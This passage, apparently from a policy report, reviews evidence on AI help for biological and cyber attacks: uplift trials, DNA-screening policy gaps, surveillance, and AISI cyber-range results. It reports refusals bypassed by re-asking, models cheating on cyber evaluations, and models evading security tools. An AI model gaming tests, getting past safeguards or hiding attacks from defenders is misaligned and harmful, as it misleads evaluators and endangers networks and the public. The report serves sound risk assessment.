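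AI does not always help, even with written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. In the study, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. For biology, a model not yet released gave no material advantage over the internet, whether people used it from the start or to improve a plan they had already written.

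Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both kinds of use. The experts also rated the model's teaching as at least equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases, so good instruction did not reliably lead to a better plan. Nobody carried out any of the plans, and an expert's guess about whether a plan would work is a much weaker measure than a finished sample in a laboratory.

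### What forecasters expected

The Active Site result surprised most specialists, as shown by predictions the Forecasting Research Institute collected before the result was known. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute's Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

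| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do without AI. People who do this work every day may forget how hard it was to learn. But the groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

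The institute also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

Such a small change makes sense, since the question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and trained people could cause either. The forecasters still thought beginners' skills mattered. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. But they did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

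The forecasters had just been wrong about the same trial in the other direction. They may have overcorrected, particularly as they made the new forecasts before the 2026 models and the reanalysis of the advice appeared.

### The models are now old

The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running, according to a commentary by one of its authors published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so trials of this kind cannot inform most release decisions. The commentary proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

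No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and the newer evidence is mostly companies' own judgements. Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It chose the model's safeguards with these risks in mind.

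The first part of that judgement is compatible with the Active Site result, because Mythos 5.1 is a much later model and "meaningfully help" is a looser standard than completing three tasks. The second part has drawn outside criticism from MCNAIR, whose *Review of the CB Risk Determination* objects that it depends on tests requiring a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for this higher level of danger since May 2026. However, testing whether a model can replace experts may unavoidably take experts' time.

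### How much help would be dangerous

A trial result means little for policy unless somebody has said what size of effect would matter. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, tries to specify that size in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI. The report covers only the danger of an individual or very small group causing an epidemic, and leaves out governments and larger organisations.

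Righetti identifies three abilities whose absence currently holds such attackers back, and proposes a threshold for AI help with each. A model would cross the first, "Virus Discovery", if it could help people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic. It would cross the second, "AI Lab Coach", if it could teach the practical skills needed to make a virus, and the third, "AI Ops Coach", if it could help plan and organise an attack.

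A model would reach the laboratory threshold if a randomised trial showed that AI help raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus of a specified complexity. It would reach the planning threshold if a panel of experts judged AI-assisted plans satisfactory. Neither the Active Site trial nor the study by Gupta and colleagues came near these results in biology, although neither followed Righetti's definition exactly. Active Site's tasks, in particular, were easier than the full job of making a virus.

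If a model crossed both of these thresholds and nobody added new safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Because an epidemic could kill millions, expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

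A trial that finds no significant effect offers only limited reassurance, mainly because it can miss a small increase that matters. Righetti estimates that about 1% of science and engineering graduates could already make such a virus. An increase of one percentage point would double the number of capable graduates, but a trial with 150 participants could not detect it. These estimates are mostly informed guesses, because hardly anyone has ever attempted such an attack and there is little data on how many people would try or how often they would fail.

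### Whether beginners are the right people to test

People with partial training may also be a greater concern than beginners. They know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer, and may need help with only one or two steps. A better model would probably help them before it helped complete beginners, so a trial of beginners could detect the risk late.

Evidence on how much AI helps experts is limited. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 experts and 50 students in a written exercise, the experts' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In a later Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates wrote considerably better plans with a model than with the internet alone, but none of the plans was fully workable. No published trial appears to have compared experts doing physical laboratory work with and without AI. According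 to METR's commentary, experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

The case for studying beginners is that they far outnumber experts. In Righetti's estimates, crossing the two thresholds would raise the share of people who could make a virus from 20% to 40% among laboratory biologists with doctorates, and from 1% to 11% among science and engineering graduates. He counts about 150,000 of these biologists and 20 million of these graduates, so about 30,000 more biologists and two million more graduates would be able to make one. He assumes that a biologist is several times more likely than a graduate to attempt an attack, but that does not make up for the difference in numbers.

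Both groups therefore need testing, for different reasons. Experts may provide the earlier warning, while a change among beginners would affect far more people.

### AI agents in the laboratory

In all these trials, a person did the laboratory work. If an AI agent could run the laboratory itself, the person's lack of skill would matter much less, and researchers have recently built systems that can do part of this.

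In November 2026, Xu, Jia and colleagues (*LabApprentice*) connected the model Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm on a chemistry bench. The tasks were harmless, such as pouring liquid to a target weight, heating a beaker and measuring electrical conductivity. The agent wrote its own programs for the arm and stored the ones that worked. After each step, it recorded its assessment of what had happened and checked it against an instrument reading, which let it correct some mistakes before going on.

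The agent took 22 to 59% less time on the last run of each repeated task than on the first. It then combined its stored programs in a four-hour procedure to make two samples of a conductive gel. One was as conductive as a gel that a person had made by hand from the same recipe, and the other was more conductive but within the normal range. A human operator stood by throughout to refill supplies, exchange containers and change cables, and the work involved no biology.

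AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses AI agents to turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments and to control the instruments that carry them out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replaced materials, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations included no work with living cells or animals, and nobody measured how much the system would help a beginner.

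OpenAI had an outside group, Sequitur Research, test how much of a laboratory project its GPT-6.2 Astra model can carry out by itself. The project involved three harmless organisms and was entirely simulated, according to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. A simulation can test whether an agent plans sensibly and responds to results, but it can't include spills, contaminated samples or jammed machines that its designers didn't anticipate.

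No AI agent in these tests did biological work in a real laboratory without skilled people to set it up and keep it running. Automation could still let someone with no training request an experiment from a laboratory like AutoDNA, but the laboratory's skilled staff would then have a chance to notice what the experiment was for.

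## Biology: checks on materials, laboratories and outbreaks

Someone planning a biological attack with a model's help still has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and release the agent. At these steps, the chance that somebody notices and stops the plan (d) depends mostly on suppliers, regulators, laboratory operators and health officials. Their checks also apply to people who use open-weight models.

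### Checks on customers

Before shipping an order, suppliers of biological samples, chemicals and laboratory equipment can check that the buyer belongs to a real institution and has a plausible use for the purchase. Suppliers decide for themselves how much to ask about most ordinary laboratory goods, although about forty governments coordinate export controls on certain organisms and equipment.

These checks have worked at least once. In 1995 an American supplier of microbe samples became suspicious of a customer in Ohio who had ordered dangerous bacteria and kept asking why they were late. The supplier had already sent the samples but alerted the authorities, and police found them unopened in his car. Owning such bacteria was not itself a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

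A single case can't show how often such checks succeed. Suppliers rarely publish how many customers they turn away, and nobody can count the dangerous ones they accept. Materials from abroad may get little further scrutiny. US border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

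Licensing customers is one way to strengthen checks on them, because suppliers would no longer have to guess at a stranger's intentions. The EESC, a committee that advises EU lawmakers, recommends treating the most sensitive biological products like the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, with a licence for each user allowed to receive them. But licensing would slow down honest researchers, who make up nearly all the customers.

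### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories now order DNA made to a sequence they send to a company, or print it themselves on a *benchtop synthesiser*, instead of extracting it from living things. In *synthesis screening*, software compares a customer's order with a list of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous organisms or toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it, report it or ask the customer to explain it.

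*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening back to 2002, when scientists showed that they could build a virus chemically. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA companies used it voluntarily. The government became involved in stages. Guidance described in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of anyone receiving a sequence of concern and keep records of the transfer.

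In April 2024 the White House went further and said that anyone using federal money for life sciences research would have to buy from suppliers that screened. A year later, a new administration ordered a revision, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The table shows the main changes, as described in a Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and a CITI Program guide for research organisations, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

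| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms that screening works | Mainly the suppliers themselves | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests screeners and suppliers |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screeners, to federal authorities such as the FBI |
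| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Recipients of federal life sciences money |

Approved suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A research institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

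The policy's main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money may buy from anyone. NTI points out that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everybody, while those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST's work under it depends on the available budget.

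Only Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make DNA signed an open letter calling for it to do so, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would help DNA companies that already screen, because they compete with others that save money by not screening. AI companies would benefit if less depended on their own safeguards.

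A bill from senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every gene synthesis supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and tests by people posing as attackers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a bipartisan House bill on the same subject, introduced on 31 August and sent to committee. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is urging the next Congress to combine the two approaches and pass a law early in its term.

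Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that an American law would have some effect abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their access to US customers. Hopkins also warns of congressional gridlock and of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it.

The European Union has no common screening rule in force. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed EU-wide law, says that national rules on screening are "divergent or absent" and that this weakens prevention and puts careful companies at a disadvantage. The proposal would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesisers. It would also create an advisory group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models used in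 biology, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains.

Unlike the American policy, an EU regulation would apply regardless of who funded the research. But the European Parliament and the national governments must both agree to it, and in June 2026 the legislative tracker BILL listed the proposal as still at its first reading in Parliament. The screening duties are a small part of a large law, and disputes over other parts could delay them. EU Reporter expects political battles over the proposal's extra patent-style protection for some medical products.

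The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024, and no British law appears to have made it mandatory since. So in late 2026, none of the three had a law in force that required every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

### How well screening works

There appears to be no public case of DNA screening stopping an attack. This is weak evidence against screening, because very few people attempt such attacks and a refused customer may give up. Tests are better evidence of how well it works. In one published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that most of the suppliers they tried filled orders that screening should have stopped, and there appears to be no public retest showing whether this has improved. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported a separate weakness in widely used screening software, and the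 developers fixed most of it before the results were published.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set out what the organisation hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order through.

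Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a refusal. If the supplier only cancels the order, the buyer can retry without penalty, like the attacker with unlimited attempts, and the chance of eventual success is much higher than 28%. If every refusal led to an investigation that stopped the plan, the chance of success would stay at 28%. The reporting rules in the new US policy are therefore at least as important as the screening itself, provided that somebody follows up the reports.

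Following up flagged orders will take a lot of work. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Staff would have to check about 1,000 honest orders to find the dangerous one. These numbers are invented, but any check for something so rare will mostly produce false alarms, and staff who have cleared hundreds of them may start to expect the next one to be false too.

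Joshua and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but the public would then find it harder to judge whether screening works. NIST could publish overall results without naming suppliers, which would at least show whether they were improving as a group.

AI is also changing what people order, because biological design tools can propose proteins unlike any in nature. NTI wants NIST to test screeners on AI-designed sequences. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without harming their function. The mark can help a supplier recognise designs from tools that add it, but an unmarked design may have come from an AI tool that doesn't.

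### Rules on dangerous organisms and laboratories

In the United States, the rules on holding dangerous organisms are much stricter than those on ordering DNA. After the Ohio case, Congress regulated transfers of the most dangerous organisms and toxins, and in 2002 it extended the controls to possession. Laboratories, whether private or federally funded, must register with the health or agriculture department and submit to inspections, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. Britain has had similar controls since 2001, when Parliament required laboratories to tell the government before keeping listed organisms and gave police the power to demand better security.

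Such laws let police charge someone before an attack happens, closing the gap that hampered Japanese police in the 1990s. Access rules offer less protection against people who already have permission. In 2001, letters containing a lethal biological agent were posted to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory who worked with the agent legitimately. He died before he could face trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the material came from.

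The rules also depend on officials knowing that a laboratory exists. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The warehouse contained an unlicensed laboratory with hundreds of mice and many vials labelled as infectious material. Nobody has shown that its operators planned an attack, and they seem to have mainly sold medical test kits. But no health or security agency had found the laboratory before the inspector did, and more careful operators might have gone unnoticed for longer.

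Separate rules cover research that could make an organism more dangerous. The US government issued a new policy for federally funded research of this kind in 2026. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make the rules less clear. Reviews under such a policy can catch careless projects but are unlikely to catch covert ones, because their organisers probably wouldn't apply for federal grants.

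### Laboratories run by robots

In a *cloud laboratory*, customers send instructions over the internet, and robots and a small staff carry out the experiments. This could let beginners do without practical laboratory skills. But because the work happens on the operator's premises, the operator knows who is paying, which materials arrive, what the machines do and what results come out. Few outsiders see that much of a private laboratory's work.

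A cloud laboratory could therefore make a covert plan both easier to carry out and easier to notice, raising both p and d in the earlier calculation. But d rises only if someone looks at the work. The operator may have promised its customers confidentiality, and its staff may not know enough about each project to recognise a worrying one. As the machines improve, fewer people will handle the samples, so staff will probably be less likely to notice a problem by accident. Operators would then need deliberate checks to make up for this.

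Such checks could work much like those for DNA. An operator could verify each customer, compare each experiment with a list of worrying kinds of work, and have a specialist review anything unusual. If an AI agent places the order, the operator also needs to know which person or organisation is responsible for it. The new US rule on benchtop synthesisers is a useful model because it requires the machine itself to block a job that lacks outside authorisation.

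There is little sign yet of a common standard for checking customers and experiments at remote laboratories, and operators and standards bodies have published far less about these checks than about those for DNA orders. The 2026 US policy covers the DNA and the synthesisers that federally funded laboratories buy, but not most of the other work a robot might do with them. No operator appears to have published a test of whether its staff would spot a harmful project. It is plausible that cloud laboratories make misuse easier to detect, but there is almost no evidence for this yet.

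A group that can afford its own robots would not have to worry about an outside operator. It would still need skilled people to set up and maintain the machines, but probably fewer as the equipment becomes easier to use.

### Disease surveillance

If every earlier check fails, the first sign of an attack may be sick people. National and local health agencies run *disease surveillance*, the continuous collection of information about illness. Laws in most countries require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases. Under international rules, a government has 48 hours to assess a serious event and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization if the event could threaten other countries. Some agencies also test sewage, which can show that an infection is spreading before many people have seen a doctor.

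Disease monitoring systems exist mainly for natural outbreaks, and most of the evidence about these systems comes from such outbreaks. Health authorities in Wuhan publicly reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. Later genetic modelling suggested that the virus behind COVID-19 had begun spreading among people between mid-October and mid-November, a detection lag of roughly six to eleven weeks. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and call for systems that are always ready.

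Even a short delay matters a lot with a contagious disease. If cases double every four days, a delay of one week multiplies them by about 3.4, and four weeks by 128.

When an agent doesn't spread from person to person, the harm is largely done at the moment of release, though early recognition still helps doctors treat the people exposed. The first anthrax letters of 2001 were postmarked 18 September, and doctors in Florida confirmed the first case on 4 October. Several other people were already ill by then but had not been correctly diagnosed.

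Some governments have tried to detect a release before anyone falls ill. Since 2003 the US BioWatch programme has sampled the air in more than thirty American cities. In its first decade or so it raised more than a hundred alarms, and none turned out to be an attack. Government auditors concluded in 2015 that officials lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. Because attacks are so rare, the lack of a confirmed one can't show whether the system would catch one.

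Health officials can also detect an outbreak without realising that it was an attack. In autumn 1984, 751 people in a small Oregon town fell ill after eating at local restaurants. Officials noticed almost immediately and traced the illness to salad bars, but they suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. Members of a religious group had deliberately contaminated the food. Investigators established this only a year later, after the group's leader fell out with some of his deputies and publicly accused them.

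## Cyber: how much of an attack models can complete in tests

Testers can't safely rehearse a biological attack, but they can let a model carry out an entire computer attack inside a simulated network. Models have improved very quickly at this. In March 2026, no model had completed AISI's main simulated attack. By December, AISI had reported that two models completed a much harder one in every run that finished. These results are good evidence about p, the chance that a step works, but very poor evidence about d, the chance of detection, because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

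### How a range test works

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four connected sections. Its builders planted security weaknesses that form a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish.

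The test begins after an intruder has got into the network, so it leaves out the first stage of a real attack. The model has a goal and some tools. It enters commands without human help, using each result to choose the next one. The testers record which steps it completes.

A run ends when the model succeeds or uses up its budget of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The budget for "The Last Ones" is 100 million tokens, which covers everything the model reads as well as its commands and reasoning. AISI usually repeats the test ten times and reports the average number of steps and the number of runs that reached the end.

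Neither figure directly measures harm. An attacker who wants one database might find it halfway through, so an incomplete run can still be a serious attack. Some steps are also much harder than others, so a model that completes 16 of the 32 hasn't necessarily done half the work.

### From two steps to a full takeover

In March 2026 AISI published results for seven models on two ranges. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on "The Last Ones", while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Models did much worse on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system.

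A month later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the same 100-million-token budget. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the part of that range that resembles an ordinary office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

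AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance, since a model that succeeds three times in ten might have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before, so the newer version's success on it is better evidence that it had improved.

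A small improvement on each step can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would complete the attack in 30% of runs. Raising that to 98.4% would increase the completion rate to 60%. This helps explain how models went from never finishing the attack to finishing it regularly within a few months.

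By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a news report on AISI's results.

### What a larger budget buys

A model may fail a range test because it ran out of tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. When AISI published the Mythos Preview results, it expected that model to do better with more than 100 million.

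*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect on seven sets of tests, two of them in cybersecurity. Larger token budgets improved results in several fields, and newer models generally made better use of them. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate both a new model's ability and its lead over older ones. In the cyber tests, extra tokens helped even though models learned only whether they had completed the task and got no hints about partial progress.

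Most attackers can also afford larger budgets. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. On shorter cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI found that runs cost around $10 on average. A model's failure at a low budget is therefore weak support for an inability argument, unless the testers have reason to think that a larger budget wouldn't help.

In a range, extra tokens have no drawback except their cost. In a defended network, an intruder who uses ten times as many tokens may enter many more commands and stay much longer, which gives the defenders more chances to notice. A larger token budget could therefore help much less there, or not at all.

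### Open-weight models

Results for open-weight models matter especially for covert plans because no AI company monitors how people use them. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, got about as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. On shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

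GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell from its progress whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. If a model lacks the skill for one step, someone with hacking experience might get it further by doing that step for it.

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, they would have matched Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would make the same jump. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models.

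Cost is unlikely to limit users of these models. AISI estimated that a full-budget range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far. Safeguards also did little to stop the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

### Cyber time horizons

Building a range takes months, so AISI mainly tracks the trend with shorter tasks. It uses the results to calculate each model's time horizon, now usually at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% used in many earlier figures.

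For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI expects the model to succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began releasing *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The revision reflected faster progress, and it raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

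Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

These estimates rest on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months for the February estimate. Errors in how long the tasks take humans could matter more. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some successes may overstate their hacking skill.

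Other researchers have found similar rates of growth. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) cites a June 2025 estimate of about five months.

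The horizons themselves differ much more. Peters measured a horizon of six minutes at a 50% success rate for the best models of June 2025, while AISI's figure for mid-2025 was over an hour. The two used different tasks, and Peters allowed the models only one try. Because a horizon depends heavily on how testers measure it, comparing models within one study is safer than comparing them across several.

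AISI is also running out of hard tasks for its measure. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. If a model solves nearly every task, its success rate doesn't fall to 80% at any length tested, so nobody can calculate its horizon.

AISI allows models only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on a cyber range. This limit keeps the measure usable for comparing new models with old ones, but it also makes the new ones look weaker than they are.

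### A harder network

AISI then built networks that were harder to attack. It spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

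AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike "The Last Ones", the range has strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. The models had to find a route themselves and gain control of the research part of the network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
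| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed "The Last Ones" but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which shows how much harder the new range was. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The two successful models also ran their own experiments and built or repaired tools when existing ones were not enough. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

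GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can defeat this network but is much weaker evidence about other networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several of AISI's own reservations. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so from the planned position they might have taken longer or failed more often. AISI had also turned off one form of protection that did not work well in the simulation, and it judged success by a single narrow goal.

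Zero Energy is also a small network that runs entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. It lacks the old, neglected systems that accumulate in a real company. A real network might be easier to break into because of those systems, or harder because of protections missing from the simulation. AISI adds that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

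Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate in scenarios covering a full attack rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of tests on real software and hardware, the rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy and from 17% to 39% on those labelled hard. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Despite its perfect record on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra still failed many of these tests.

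Even so, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in leading models changes the risks for all organisations. A few hundred dollars is little compared with the value of a company's research, and an attacker could target many companies.

### Nobody was watching

None of AISI's range results shows whether a model could finish an attack unnoticed. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts, so AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It planned to add monitoring and real-time responses to later tests, but its ranges still had no active defenders in July.

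Zero Energy's machines ran *endpoint protection*, software that looks for suspicious activity on each computer and can block it. But the range had no people or AI systems responding to alerts. Automatic blocking can make a step harder, which lowers p. If nobody investigates the alert, though, the model can try something else, and d stays close to zero.

The earlier calculation gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose two models get the same score in a range without defenders, each completing a 32-step attack in 60% of runs. One needs only one attempt at each step and the other needs five. If defenders notice and stop 2% of attempts, the first model's chance of success falls to about 31% and the second's to about 2%.

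The 2% figure is invented, and AISI's published averages do not include the number of detectable actions in each run. Counting the alerts in existing tests would help, but it would not measure how well a model could hide, because a model with no reason to avoid alerts may set off many that it could have avoided. A model told to stay hidden might set off fewer alerts, but it might also take longer or fail more often.

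A range also differs from a real network because it has no ordinary users. In a busy company, people log in at odd hours, install software and forget their passwords, and this activity can make an intruder hard to spot. An intruder should be easier to detect in an empty network, if someone is monitoring it. A realistic test would therefore need simulated employees as well as defenders. Without the employees, it could make detection look easier than it is.

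An AI agent could finish an attack before a typical organisation noticed it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day, while Mandiant's median intruder spent 14 days inside a network before being detected. But an agent that works without a break might set off more alerts in an hour than a human intruder, who may leave long gaps between actions, and a well-staffed security team can respond within minutes.

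Some of Irregular's tests come closer to measuring secrecy. One set of short challenges covers three skills, including *evasion*, which means getting past security tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so it left at most two evasion challenges unsolved. But getting past a tool once in a short exercise, with repeated tries, is much easier than staying hidden throughout a long attack, when a single failure may alert the defenders.

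Testers could measure detection lag directly on a cyber range with defenders. They would record when the attack began, when the first alert appeared, when a defender recognised the attack and whether the response came in time. They would also need to include days without an attack to see how often the defenders raised false alarms. No one appears to have published such a test of a late-2026 model. For now, the best evidence about whether defenders notice AI-assisted attacks comes from the traces that real attackers have left.

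## Real misuse of AI: what victims and AI companies detected

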